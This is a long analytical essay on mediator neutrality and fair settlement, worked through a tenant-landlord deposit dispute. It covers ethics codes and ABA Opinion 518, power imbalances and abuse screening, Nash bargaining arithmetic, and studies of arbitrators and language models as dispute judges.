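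In his hardest case, an employer and a union agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. The mediator should ask whether the policy is lawful, whether the parties could accept its principle if it applied to everyone, and whether public authorities would overturn it. If they persist, the mediator may withdraw as a matter of personal conscience, but the role does not require it.

The point about candour is the strongest in the exchange, though Stulberg supports it with reasoning and examples from practice, not data. It does not address the worry about absent people, who gain nothing from the candour of those in the room. That worry hardly applies to the deposit case, where few people besides the tenant and landlord have a stake. The 2025 family standards fall between the two writers' positions. Under the standards, a mediator has grounds to suspend or end a mediation if they reasonably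 believe the agreement is unconscionable or unsafe, so a judgment Stulberg had left to conscience becomes part of the job.

The two men restated their positions in 2011 on a panel with Mayer, who thinks their framing is misleading (*What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*, 2012). Mayer argues that mediators cannot guarantee fair outcomes but always affect outcomes, because even stopping one party from intimidating the other helps the intimidated party. Mayer also describes a danger that neither man raised in 1981, which is that mediators who sympathise with one party may overcompensate by going out of their way to help the other. For example, a mediator who privately thinks the tenant is right could create false balance by giving the carpet claim extra weight in order to feel fair.

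### Unobtainable and undeserved

Stulberg's mediator is neutral but still gives parties unwelcome news. One of the roles he lists is "agent of reality", which means telling a party, as candidly as possible, that it will not achieve its aim in these negotiations.

Stulberg's example is a union that asks for five more days of holiday while the employer wants longer working hours. In the union's caucus, the mediator points out that 21 of the 33 members already have 33 days off in a 240-day working year. The employer is trying to get time back, so it will move very little on holidays. The mediator suggests conceding on holidays in exchange for the day after Thanksgiving, which members would make up later. In the employer's caucus, the mediator asks why it resists that idea, since it would lose no working time. The mediator never tells either side that it is right or wrong, and Stulberg thinks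 a mediator should not describe a party's proposal as reasonable or fair.

A mediator who tells a party "you won't get this" is predicting what the other side can afford and will concede, based on listening to that side. "You aren't owed this" is a judgement about facts and rules, and it rests on evidence such as photographs and bills, and on the law. Either statement can be true without the other. If the landlord refuses to return more than $1,000, the tenant cannot obtain $1,800 in mediation, though a judge would probably award it. When a mediator reports only what is obtainable, a party can easily mistake the effect of bargaining power for a judgement on the merits.

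A forecast of a court's decision is also a prediction, but it concerns the merits, because the judge would apply the rules to the facts. A tenant who hears both that the landlord will not go above $1,000 today and that a judge would probably order $1,800 can make an informed choice. Stulberg's mediator can help the tenant make that choice without giving an opinion. Stulberg expects mediators to explain relevant statutes and to press parties for proposals "justified by facts and supported by principles". Under that description, a mediator could ask the landlord for the carpet bill and explain who has to prove the damage.

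### The dispute over evaluation

Riskin's grid distinguishes evaluative mediators, who assume that the parties want guidance on the proper grounds for a settlement, from facilitative mediators, who assume that the parties understand their own situation and can work out a better solution than the mediator could.

Lela Love, a law professor and mediator, answered in 1997 with *The Top Ten Reasons Why Mediators Should Not Evaluate*. Her best argument is that evaluation changes how the parties behave and gives them a verdict without the usual safeguards. If the parties expect the mediator to assess their claims, each has a reason to argue as if before a judge and hide its weak points. If the assessment is wrong, they cannot appeal. Private caucuses add to the danger. If the landlord alleges in a caucus that the tenant kept a large dog, the mediator may lower the estimate of what the tenant would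 win without the tenant ever hearing the allegation or having a chance to answer it. A judge would hear the allegation with both parties present.

The best argument for letting mediators evaluate rests on self-determination itself. If a tenant does not know that the landlord must prove the damage, and the mediator stays silent, the tenant cannot make an informed decision about a $1,000 offer. Under the codes, mediators should refer such people to a lawyer. In *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, Waldman (2026) asks what a mediator should do when the party cannot find or afford one. Jeffrey Stempel, one of Love's critics, argued in 1997 that mediators needed the flexibility to evaluate when the case called for it.

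American rules have moved towards allowing evaluation, as Waldman shows. In 1999, North Carolina's mediators could ask whether a proposed settlement was feasible but could never give an opinion on it. The state's court-connected mediators may now give one as a last resort, if a party or lawyer asks. Virginia's 2000 guidance let mediators hand over statutes and brochures, but not predict a result by applying the law to the facts. California mediators may explain how the law applies to a dispute, as long as they do not also advise a party on what position to take. Florida's mediators may discuss the merits and possible outcomes, but may not predict how the judge assigned to the case will rule.

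Love did not object to neutral evaluation itself, but she wanted people who offered a mix of evaluation and mediation to call it that, which is close to the consent rule in the Model Standards. Her objection about safeguards is also much weaker when the assessment uses only documents that both parties have seen and can dispute.

### What a lawyer-mediator may say

In October 2025, the ABA's ethics committee issued *Formal Opinion 518* on misleading statements by lawyers who mediate. The American Arbitration Association explains in *Taking ABA Ethics Opinion 518 for a Test Drive* that such opinions are advisory but powerful.

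A lawyer representing a party may bluff about how little the client would accept and overstate the strength of the client's case, because the other side expects this and discounts it. The parties don't have the same reason to discount what a mediator tells them. The committee therefore applies the profession's general ban on dishonesty and misrepresentation to lawyer-mediators without the allowance for bluffing. In a 2006 footnote, it had said that mediators should not face a stricter standard of truthfulness than advocates.

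Under Opinion 518, a lawyer-mediator may not say "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" when they know that it isn't. They must not mislead a party about the strength or weakness of a case. They may pass on a bluff if they make clear whose statement it is, but they may not suggest that they believe it if they know it is false. Suppose the landlord has admitted in a caucus that keeping $300 would settle the matter, but asks the mediator to tell the tenant that anything under $900 is out of the question. The mediator may report that the landlord says so, but may not add "and I think that's final."

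The rule also prohibits a deliberate form of false balance. A mediator who knows that the tenant's case is much stronger misleads both parties if they tell each that the case could go either way, even if they hope to make both more willing to compromise. Silence about the merits is not in itself a breach, and neither is an honest mistake.

A lawyer-mediator has extra duties towards a party who has no lawyer. The mediator must tell that party that the mediator does not represent them and, if the party does not seem to understand, explain how a mediator differs from a client's own lawyer. The committee also thinks it prudent to let the party discuss what this means. If the party asks for legal advice, the mediator should explain the role again and suggest consulting a lawyer.

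A mediator should not tell any party, represented or not, that a settlement is in that party's best interest, because the party might think the mediator is protecting them as a lawyer must protect a client. The mediator may predict how a tribunal would rule, but should not use the prediction to argue that settling is in the party's best interest. In the deposit case, the mediator may say "a judge would probably order $1,800 returned" but should not add "so it is in your best interest to take $1,700 today."

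Waldman doubts that this line restricts mediators much, since the opinion lets them provide truthful information that makes the answer obvious. She also objects to its description of the job as helping parties settle whether or not that serves their interests, because she had always aimed to leave both better off than they would be in court. Greenspan (2026) thinks there is no cause for alarm for experienced lawyer-mediators, who may still make a mediator's proposal, a set of settlement terms the mediator offers to both sides.

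The line still marks a difference in what a mediator can know. A forecast depends on documents and law, which the mediator can examine. Whether $1,700 today is better than $1,800 in three months depends on how badly the tenant needs the money, which the tenant can judge better. Waldman's doubt is more persuasive when the forecast leaves only one sensible choice.

### Which duties would bind software

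Mayer divides neutrality into five elements: a mediator's connections and stakes, behaviour, feelings, how the parties perceive the mediator, and the intention to be fair. Rules about connections assume that the mediator is a person with a life outside the mediation. Mayer's examples of connections include mediating a niece's divorce, owning shares in a company that is a party, and depending on a large law firm for referrals. The Model Standards on gifts and on relationships after the mediation are also rules about connections.

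An AI mediator has no family ties to the parties, but the company that runs it may have one of them as a customer. The AI may also have helped one party, such as a tenant, draft a demand letter the week before. If it can still draw on that conversation, it has the kind of prior involvement that a human mediator would have to disclose.

Rules about a mediator's conduct apply to software with little change. Software can give one party more opportunity to speak, demand proof from only one of them, press for a settlement, reveal what a party said confidentially in a caucus or misstate the strength of a case. People can check its messages for these faults without deciding whether it has feelings. Opinion 518 binds only lawyers, but its reasoning applies to any mediator whose statements the parties accept without question, and they may well accept software's statements that way if they believe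 it is neutral. An AI mediator should also make clear that it is not an adviser to either party, especially to people who have used the same product for advice.

The duty to withdraw is harder to transfer to an AI system. The Model Standards depend on mediators noticing when they can no longer be impartial, and Stulberg depends on mediators' consciences leading them to refuse a discriminatory deal. Relying on software to do either would be unwise, so someone else has to test it and be able to stop it.

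The newest rules give such tasks to people and organisations. Under the 2025 family standards, mediators should obtain the parties' informed consent before using technology, expressly including AI and large language models, and should evaluate their tools regularly. The Civil Mediation Council's draft requires a clear purpose for digital tools and calls for safeguards and consent but, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, does not specifically mention AI. The Utah courts' proposed changes to their *Rules of Court-Annexed Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2026) would extend an ethics code to the facilitators who conduct online dispute resolution for the state's justice courts. When a tenant and landlord use a chatbot on their own, there is no mediator or facilitator for these rules to bind.

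## Unequal power is not the same as unequal merits

In the deposit case, the tenant has less money than the landlord and the better claim to most of the $2,000. A mediator who simply helped the weaker party would therefore usually reach the result the evidence supports. Two changes to the story would make that no longer true.

In the first variant, the landlord is a company with 3,000 apartments and a lawyer on its staff, and the tenant is behind on several bills. The company has kept the whole $2,000 deposit and can document $1,500 of its charges with dated photographs and bills for the broken door and for cigarette burns across a year-old carpet. It has already reduced the carpet charge for age. The tenant wants the whole deposit back, but a judge would probably order the return of only $500, so the tenant is mostly wrong despite being much the weaker party.

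In the second variant, the landlord is a retired bus driver who rents out one basement apartment and has already spent the deposit on a boiler. The tenant is a well-paid lawyer who could take the case to court without help. The landlord is now the weaker party but is still mostly wrong, because the evidence is the same as in the original case. The landlord can prove only the $200 for the door and owes the tenant $1,800.

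A mediator who felt sorry for the weaker party might steer both disputes towards $1,200. The company would then pay $700 more than the evidence supports, and the lawyer would receive $600 less. Both results are unwarranted side-taking, even if the motive is kind. The lawyer may choose to accept less from the bus driver, but the mediator should not make that choice for the lawyer.

Power still matters in these cases. The company's lawyer could threaten to sue the first tenant for further damage unless the tenant drops the whole claim, and a tenant who doesn't know the law might give up the $500 too. Weaker parties may need help to get what the merits support, even when that is much less than they want.

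### Equidistance and equal partiality

Mediators have long disagreed about what form this help may take. Cobb and Rifkin (1991), in *Practice and Paradox*, interviewed 15 mediators about neutrality and taped more than 30 sessions at community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts. They found two ideas in the mediators' accounts, impartiality (not siding with anyone) and equidistance (keeping the parties in balance by supporting one and then the other). Chalkey and Green (2016), in *Mediator Neutrality and the Fair Settlement of Disputes*, quote Cobb and Rifkin's description of neutrality in the second sense as "the active process by which bias is used to create symmetry".

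In the first variant, a mediator practising equidistance might spend twenty minutes helping the tenant put events in order, and might ask the company's lawyer to drop the jargon. The mediator would then help the company explain why it kept the money. The mediator would support one side at a time, but both would get support over the whole session.

Cobb and Rifkin considered impartiality and equidistance incompatible, because bias is a fault under impartiality but a tool under equidistance. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, disputed their assumption that equidistance is part of neutrality. If Feer is right, the contradiction within neutrality disappears, but mediators still have to decide how much extra help to allow a struggling party.

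Zamir (2011), in *The Disempowering Relationship Between Mediator Neutrality and Judicial Impartiality*, finds a similar conflict between staying detached from the dispute and showing each side empathy and support. Zamir argues that trying to do both leaves existing power relations in place and may shut out one party's point of view. Zamir instead proposes "equal partiality", in which the mediator looks at events from each party's perspective, helps each understand the other, and actively helps compose a new account of what happened. Gaffney discusses a related term, the "multi-partial" mediator, in *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation*.

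Both proposals work well when they help the parties explain themselves, but are riskier when they bolster the parties' claims. Suppose the mediator in the original deposit case has helped the tenant and now, for symmetry, helps the landlord tell a more convincing story about the ruined carpet. The landlord still has no photograph or bill, but the claim sounds better, and the mediator has created false balance. A jointly composed account has the same weakness, because it can help two people understand why they fell out but can't establish whether the carpet was already worn.

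### Grillo's case against even-handed mediation

Trina Grillo, a law professor who taught mediation, thought that a mediator could harm a weaker party without favouring the other. In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), she criticised compulsory mediation for divorcing parents who disagreed about custody, and was especially concerned about its effects on women.

Grillo argued that people going through a divorce are vulnerable and want others to think well of them, so a mediator's disapproval can hurt even though the mediator decides nothing. If the mediator discourages both parents from showing anger or going back over old wrongs, the same rule burdens the wronged parent more. A woman who already finds her own anger hard to accept may conclude that it is dangerous and that she is harming her children by expressing it. She also loses the chance to have a judge confirm her account of the marriage.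 If she struggles to stand up to her former husband, she may agree to terms that are bad for her or the children. Grillo also worried that prejudice about race or sex could pass unnoticed in an informal, private process.

Other research supports the point that identical treatment can have unequal effects. Chalkey and Green report that in over 80% of Cobb and Rifkin's case studies, the party the mediator let speak first set the terms in which the settlement was written. They also cite Garcia and colleagues (2002), who analysed 30 videotaped mediations and found that letting the parties choose who starts may overcome this advantage. Equal speaking time can also favour whoever has the simpler position. A landlord can say "they ruined the carpet" in a few seconds, but a tenant needs longer to explain wear and tear and the burden of proof. Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability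 of mediator neutrality*, drew on a study of community mediation to argue that a standard of neutrality could make existing inequalities worse.

*In Defense of Mediation*, a reply by Grillo's colleague Joshua Rosenberg, argues that her article judged mediation by its worst practitioners. Rosenberg said most of the article's alarming stories came from a hybrid process in which the mediator also recommended a custody arrangement to the judge. He added that a biased mediator can only encourage a bad agreement, while a biased judge can order one. He cited research in which parents who went through compulsory mediation were twice as likely to be satisfied as those who went to court without it. Women also reported more confidence in standing up for themselves.

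The comparison with judges is Rosenberg's best point. Satisfaction is weaker evidence, because a parent who doesn't know what a court would have ordered can be content with too little. One study that Grillo cited found that mothers who had mediated had higher depression scores about four weeks after their disputes ended. Rosenberg acknowledged that these mothers may have felt they gave up more than they had to. But he noted that no other study had replicated the result, and that both parents in this one thought the mediated settlements were better for the children.

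### When compensating for power becomes taking sides

Rosenberg also complained that Grillo faulted mediators whether or not they corrected an imbalance of power. The problem is older than their exchange and still unsolved. Hussein (2025), in *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution?*, describes it as a paradox in which equal treatment can entrench inequality, but correcting the inequality breaches neutrality.

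The main objection to correcting a power imbalance is that someone has to decide who is weak. According to Chalkey and Green, the legal scholar Hilary Astor points out that mediators who treat the parties differently to rebalance power rely on their own assessments, and so on their own values. Astor still thinks that fairness requires some rebalancing. The two deposit variants show how the assessment can go wrong. A mediator who assumes that landlords are more powerful than tenants would help the lawyer against the bus driver. Even in the first variant, the company may fear bad publicity more than the tenant fears losing $500.

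In *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, Stulberg (2012) argues that justice requires a mediator to be neutral about the outcome. If a mediator helps one party more, the other may also notice and resent it. In *Disputing Neutrality*, Garcia, Vise and Whitaker analysed a small-claims mediation in which a disputant accused the mediator of bias on camera. Participants rarely make such accusations to the mediator during a hearing, though some leave thinking the mediator was unfair. *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session* (2019) studied 35 community mediations and found that parties who thought the mediator had treated both sides alike also rated that mediator as more neutral.

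Most mediators say they would not compromise their neutrality to correct for unequal power. Becker (2013), whose survey Chalkey and Green discuss, analysed 86 completed questionnaires. In 73% of them, the mediator answered that unequal power was definitely not a good enough reason to give up neutrality. Half said they would not depart from neutrality to promote a fair and just outcome either.

These answers depend on what each mediator counts as a departure. Becker's respondents, for instance, were unsure whether telling the parties the likely result in court counted as one. Some mediators may help a confused party without considering it a departure. Noone and Ojelabi (2014) interviewed 21 experienced mediators and concluded that they often used covert strategies to deal with unequal power, such as asking whether a party understood what an agreement would mean. Chalkey and Green blame this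 secrecy on the demand for neutrality. They consider a fair settlement more important than neutrality, and would let mediators intervene if the parties knew and accepted beforehand how far the mediator would go.

Disclosure is an improvement, since a party cannot object to help it doesn't know about. But a mediator also needs to limit what the help is for. In the first variant, the mediator can explain to both sides that the landlord must prove the damage, give the tenant time to read the bills and stop the company's lawyer from interrupting. The same help would be available to the bus driver. These steps may cost the company money, because a better-informed tenant is less likely to give up the $500. They do not raise the $500 to $1,200, which would require the mediator to give the tenant's claim more weight than the evidence supports. The cost of going to court can also change which deals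 make sense for each side.

### Domestic abuse and people without lawyers

Sometimes one party has so much power over the other that no help in the session is enough. Writers on domestic abuse have disagreed about whether abusers and their victims should mediate at all. Krieger (2002), in *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases*, argued that compulsory mediation turned abuse back into a private matter and made abusers less accountable. Slate's *Breaking Up Is Hard Enough To Do* (2010) argued that keeping victims out of mediation probably hurt them, because the alternative was court. One victim told its author that the cross-examination during her divorce was still the worst experience of her life ten years later. The article favoured screening for violence, attention to power imbalances and separate rooms where necessary.

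The 2025 family standards from the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts also reject a blanket ban, but they require much more than separate rooms. Before asking for consent to mediate, a mediator must speak to each party separately and confidentially about past or present abuse, and must keep watching for signs of it throughout. The definition of abuse includes economic abuse and coercive control, which is harmful conduct that subordinates another person's will through violence, intimidation, isolation or similar means. A mediator therefore can't rule out abuse just because there has been no violence.

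A mediator who identifies possible abuse must ask each party in private whether they will be safe, can make their own decisions, and will have access to information about the law and their other options. The mediator then helps the parties look for safeguards, such as shuttle mediation, in which the mediator carries messages between people who never meet. If no safeguard is good enough, the mediator must help them explore another way to resolve the dispute. These steps all depend on a private conversation, which a chatbot on a couple's shared phone cannot guarantee.

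The standards also count lacking a lawyer as a possible barrier to taking part, along with financial pressure, limited literacy and difficulty with technology. The mediator should tell people without lawyers to get independent legal advice and should give them time to get it. When only one party has a lawyer present, the mediator should consider the disparity and may pause the session, bring in someone to support the other party, or end the mediation. The standards were written for family disputes, but a mediator could take the same steps when a tenant without a lawyer faces the company's lawyer.

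A mediator should not go ahead if they believe that either party is unable or unwilling to participate meaningfully. Once mediation has begun, they must suspend or end it if they reasonably believe that someone cannot take part safely and effectively. Other grounds for stopping include a party using the sessions to harass or delay, withholding information that the other side needs for an informed decision, or using mediation "to gain an advantage". Read literally, the last of these would rule out much ordinary bargaining.

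Most of these rules protect a person's ability to decide and don't affect the merits of the dispute. Someone who has suffered abuse may still have a weak claim to a particular bank account. Custody is different, because a parent's violence or controlling behavior directly affects which arrangements are safe. The mediator must help the parties write parenting plans that protect everyone's physical safety, so evidence of abuse affects both how the mediation runs and what a good agreement contains.

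### How people judge a consumer against a merchant

A person judging a dispute from outside can also be swayed by power. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 real conflicts from Dianping, a Chinese review platform similar to Yelp. Each consisted of a consumer's complaint and the merchant's response. The platform's volunteer moderators had sided with the consumer in half and with the merchant in the other half. The researchers treated merchants as the more powerful party because merchants usually have more resources, information and experience of such conflicts.

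The researchers then altered the texts in ten ways while keeping the core facts the same. Some changes added a mention of platform rules, a threat, an offer of compensation, technical language or irrelevant detail to one side's statement. In a complaint about a bakery, the irrelevant detail was a remark about a broken elevator. Fifty participants each made 70 judgments on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer. Half worked alone, and the other half also saw suggestions that they believed an AI system had written.

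Five changes made participants who worked alone more likely to support the merchant. An offer of compensation raised the share choosing "support the merchant" by 15.5 percentage points, a threat by 11.2, a mention of rules by 9.3 and a longer text by 6.0. Technical language also had a significant effect. Rules, threats and compensation increased support for the merchant whichever side brought them up. In interviews, participants said that a merchant's threat seemed official, while a consumer's seemed emotional. They saw a merchant's offer of compensation as sincere, but a consumer's request for a discount as opportunistic.

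Some of this may be reasonable. An offer of a refund can be a sign of good faith, and participants were judging which side was more reasonable or credible, not who would win in court. The effect of length is harder to excuse, since extra text from a consumer also increased support for the merchant. On the unaltered texts, participants showed no significant preference, although the estimate leaned towards merchants and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.052).

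The suggestions labelled as AI had mixed effects. They weakened the influence of threats, compensation and longer texts, and technical language no longer had a significant effect. In cases with threats, combined support for the consumer was 12.1 points higher than among participants who worked alone. But the influence of platform rules grew, and combined support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher. Participants who saw the suggestions also showed a new bias towards statements that cited an outside source, even though the inserted links were empty. One participant trusted such citations more "given the verification by AI", although nobody had verified them. Li and colleagues report the same test statistic for the effects of rules and of empty links in this group, but very different effect sizes, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

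The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, using the human moderators' verdicts and the best of their reasons, but told participants that the suggestions came from AI. The study therefore shows how people respond to advice labelled as AI, but not whether a language model would favour merchants. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because no group saw the same advice attributed to a human. The participants were all in China and averaged 26 years old. Meituan, which owns Dianping, helped to fund the work and employs three of its authors.

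Suggestions that gave only reasons against one side moved participants towards the consumer, while reasons in favour of a side, or a mixture of both, had no significant effect. Moving towards the consumer wasn't necessarily more correct, because the original moderators had backed the merchant in half of the conflicts.

To reduce the influence of status, Li and colleagues suggest calling the parties "Subject A" and "Subject B" and setting out each side's assertions and evidence in a standard form, but they have not tested this. In the original deposit case, the form would list photographs and an invoice as evidence for the door and no evidence for the carpet, whether the landlord was a company or a retired bus driver.

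## Why splitting the difference is not neutral

A mediator who has set out the evidence item by item may still have to suggest a figure. In the deposit case, the tenant wants $2,000 back and the landlord offers nothing, so the midpoint is $1,000. That figure depends only on what they have demanded, so it would be the same if the landlord had a bill for the carpet or no photograph of the door. Proposing it isn't neutral, though it looks that way because it asks both parties to give up the same amount.

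### What each side can expect without a deal

A party deciding whether to settle should compare the offer with what would happen otherwise. A judge might order more or less than $1,800, but suppose the possible awards average out at that figure, called the expected award. Suppose also that a hearing would cost each side $150 in fees, travel and lost time, which neither could recover. The tenant can then expect to end up with $1,650 by suing, and the landlord can expect to lose $1,950. Any payment between those two figures, known as the settlement range, leaves both better off than a hearing would. The range is $300 wide because the parties together save that much by staying out of court.

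The $1,000 midpoint is $650 below the bottom of the range. Settling there would save the same $300, but the landlord would do $950 better than in court and the tenant $650 worse. A tenant who knew the likely award would refuse $1,000 unless suing would cost them at least $800 or they had some other reason to give up money. If a chatbot proposes $1,000 without mentioning the likely award, its proposal therefore depends on the tenant not knowing that figure, whether or not the developer intended this.

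Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, to pick a point within the range. It starts from the disagreement point, meaning what each party would get without a deal, and selects the deal that makes the product of the two parties' gains as large as possible. If the landlord pays x dollars, the product is:

(x − 1,650) × (1,950 − x)

The product of the two gains is largest at $1,800, where each party gains $150 and the product is 22,500. At $1,700, the tenant would gain $50 and the landlord $250, for a product of 12,500. If both parties care only about the money and value each dollar equally, the solution always splits the gain equally. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models haggling over prices, uses this solution as a baseline for describing deals, not as a test of whether they are fair.

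By the same formula, $1,000 would be the right answer if neither party could have any of the $2,000 until they agreed. Their gains would then be x and 2,000 − x, and the product would be largest at x = 1,000. The deposit is different because a court will divide it if the parties don't.

Many people seem to share the intuition behind Nash's solution. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants to pick the "best compromise" among proposals that would help three groups of equal size. In one example, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third, and another cut it by $51 for everyone. The lopsided proposal has a larger total saving ($203 against $153), but the even one has a much larger product (132,651 against 10,201). When one proposal had the larger total and another had the larger product, participants strongly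 preferred the one with the larger product. However, none of the groups had a prior right to the savings, and all had the same disagreement point, so the experiment doesn't show how people would divide money that already belonged mostly to one side.

### How a midpoint rewards exaggeration

Suppose a less honest landlord adds a claim for $1,000 of kitchen damage that never happened. The landlord now says the tenant owes $1,000, so settling at the midpoint between that and a full refund gives the landlord $500 for a false claim.

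Few mediators would ignore the evidence completely, but one might start from the merits and then drift part of the way towards the middle. If w is the weight the mediator gives to the midpoint, and the expected award stands for the merits, then:

proposal = (1 − w) × merits + w × midpoint

With w = 0.3, the original case gives 0.7 × $1,800 + 0.3 × $1,000, or $1,560. After the invented claim, the proposal falls to $1,410. Each dollar a party adds to its demand shifts the midpoint by 50 cents and the proposal by w/2, here 15 cents. A party that invents a $1,000 claim therefore gains $150. Even the original $1,560 is less than an informed tenant should accept. In this case, any weight above about 0.19 puts the proposal outside the settlement range.

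The tenant can exaggerate too. A tenant who demanded the maximum penalty for bad faith, without evidence of it, would be asking for $6,000. If the landlord's position were still $0, the same mediator would propose $2,160, which is more than the landlord would expect to lose in court. When both parties inflate their demands, the effects partly cancel, but the proposal still favors whoever inflates more, and a party who states an honest position gets a worse result than if they had exaggerated.

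Economists have studied the same incentive in bargaining over prices. *Used Car Salesbots?* adapts a 1983 game in which a buyer and a seller each name a price, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite Chatterjee and Samuelson's original analysis as finding that buyers have reason to understate what the goods are worth to them and sellers have reason to overstate it. Blind bidding, in which software compares confidential offers, creates the same incentive if the settlement is set at the midpoint of the offers.

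### How power enters the equal split

The equal split doesn't depend on demands. As long as both parties expect a judge to reject the kitchen claim, it stays at $1,800. But it does depend on power. Suppose the tenant has moved to another city and would lose several days' pay by coming back, so that suing costs $600. The tenant can now expect only $1,200 from court, the range runs from $1,200 to $1,950, and the equal split falls to $1,575. The general formula is:

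equal split = expected award + (landlord's costs − tenant's costs) ÷ 2

The evidence about the door and the carpet hasn't changed, but the tenant gets $225 less because going to court would cost the tenant more than the landlord. If the landlord faced the $600 in costs and the tenant the $150, the formula would give the tenant $2,025, more than the whole deposit.

Nash's solution is therefore better as a forecast of what two informed bargainers might agree on than as a measure of what one owes the other. A mediator who suggests $1,575 should explain that a judge would probably order $1,800 and that the difference comes from the tenant's costs. The mediator could also tell both parties whether they can attend the hearing by video. If that brought the tenant's costs back to $150, the equal split would return to $1,800 without the mediator giving the tenant's claim extra weight.

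### Do human arbitrators split the difference?

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may order whatever settlement seems right. Critics of its use in labour disputes argued that arbitrators tended to split the difference, so unions and employers held on to extreme positions instead of making concessions. They called this the "chilling" of bargaining.

In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman (1984) assumed that arbitrators want to be hired again, which gives them reason both to avoid awards that either side would find unacceptable and to keep a reputation for following the facts. In their model, the award is a weighted average of the parties' offers and an "appropriate award", which is what the arbitrator would order based on the facts without knowing the offers. The formula for the drifting mediator is a special case in which both offers have equal weight.

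In their model, unlike the formula with a fixed w, the arbitrator relies more on the facts as the gap between the offers grows, because offers are a good guide to what both sides could accept only when they are close together. A mediator who behaved like this would make exaggeration risky. If the kitchen claim led the mediator to cut w from 0.3 to 0.1, the proposal would rise from $1,560 to $1,670, and the lie would cost the landlord $110.

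Farber and Bazerman tested the model by asking practising arbitrators to decide 25 invented cases. Records of real cases would have been less useful, because parties base their offers on facts that researchers may never see. The decisions strongly supported the model, which suggests that the arbitrators considered the offers but did not simply split the difference.

The same arbitrators also decided each case under final-offer rules, which force the arbitrator to choose one party's last offer unchanged. These rules were a response to the complaint about chilling. In Farber and Bazerman's model, arbitrators pick whichever offer is closer to the award they consider appropriate, and their views of that award were nearly the same under both sets of rules.

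In the deposit dispute, these rules penalise extreme positions. If the tenant asks for $2,000 and the landlord offers nothing, the tenant wins the full $2,000, because it is only $200 from the appropriate $1,800. The landlord would do better to offer $1,650, which is $150 away and would beat the tenant's demand. The tenant then has reason to come down to $1,900. The disadvantage is that the arbitrator can't order $1,800 unless one side proposes it. A mediator can't use this method directly, because a mediator has no power to impose either offer.

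An award in the middle doesn't prove that the arbitrator split the difference. In *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, Farber (1981) argued that parties tend to place their offers on either side of the award they expect. If the tenant and the landlord both expected $1,800, they might ask for $2,000 and offer $1,600. An arbitrator who awarded $1,800 without looking at those offers would still land exactly halfway between them.

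Farber wrote about interest arbitration, in which an arbitrator sets the terms of a new contract, such as next year's wages. The deposit case is closer to rights arbitration, in which an arbitrator applies an existing contract or law. In *Beyond Baby-Splitting*, Colvin and Pike (2013) studied rights cases, using all 440 employment arbitrations that the American Arbitration Association closed with an award in 2008. They looked at whether arbitrators split the difference by awarding part of each claim, or by letting employers and employees win about equally often over time.

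They found little sign of either. Employees won 24.7% of the claims they brought under arbitration procedures written by the employer. Only 17 of 196 awards under employers' procedures gave the claimant between 20% and 80% of the sum claimed. The largest group received nothing, and the next largest received more than 80%. Partial awards were more common where the employee had negotiated an individual contract. They made up 26% of the results in claims those employees brought, but most results were still near one end or the other.

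Studies of commercial arbitration also suggest that splitting the difference is uncommon. The American Arbitration Association studied 2,547 disputes between businesses that ended in awards in 2017. The Corporate Counsel Business Journal reports that 5.5% of the awards were between 41% and 60% of the claim. If awards had been spread evenly from nothing to the full claim, about a fifth would have fallen in that range. The association sells arbitration and has an interest in this result, but *Putting the Baby to Rest* (Greenbaum, 2015) also found few compromises in a random sample of more than 400 commercial awards. Compromises were somewhat more likely when two companies were in dispute than when one party was a consumer.

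These figures are good evidence against routine halving, but they don't show that the awards were correct. An arbitrator who gave every claimant all or nothing at random would produce the same pattern. In the deposit case, a partial award is the likely result because the landlord can prove one item out of three. To tell a justified partial award from a reflexive one, researchers need to know the facts of each case, as Farber and Bazerman did.

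Many people still believe that arbitrators split the difference. In a 2011 survey by the research organisation RAND, which Greenbaum discusses, 70% of the company lawyers who responded agreed that they do. The belief matters even if it is wrong, because parties decide how much to concede based on what they expect the arbitrator to do. If tenants and landlords come to think that a chatbot favours the midpoint, they will have reason to inflate their claims before they consult it, whether or not it does.

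### Do language models drift to the middle?

A direct test would be to give a model the same evidence several times while changing only the parties' demands. If adding $1,000 to the landlord's demand lowered the model's proposal by $150, its w would be 0.3. The lease dispute that Myer Sankary mediated can't be used for this test because it had only one set of demands. In that dispute, ChatGPT's figure was $60,000 below the midpoint between the parties' positions.

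*Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines a related question, how models handle two conflicting instructions of equal authority, such as to write from a buyer's and from a seller's point of view. The models commonly took one side and rarely left the conflict unresolved. Overall, 65% of their compromises were at the midpoint, but in the conflict between buyer and seller only 30% were, and 62% leaned towards the buyer. The models evidently have no fixed habit of splitting the difference, though the two instructions had equal authority and neither had evidence behind it.

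Models also don't seem to rule evenly for both sides. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between customers and a cryptocurrency exchange, in which the model had to rule for one side. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. A newer version, Claude Opus 4.8, applied the burden of proof more strictly and ruled differently from Opus 4.7 in 11 cases, ten of them in favour of the exchange. The models could not award part of a claim, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they could choose the amount.

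Earlier models did not generally favor equal shares either. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to divide goods among people. The models often chose efficient divisions over equal ones and allowed large inequalities.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had eight models grade texts, sometimes after showing them a low score presented as the result of an earlier evaluation. These scores were random, but seven of the eight models gave lower grades after seeing them. A landlord's figure might similarly pull a model's estimate towards it. However, it is reasonable to give some weight to what looks like another examiner's mark, and a model may give less weight to a number from someone who wants the money.

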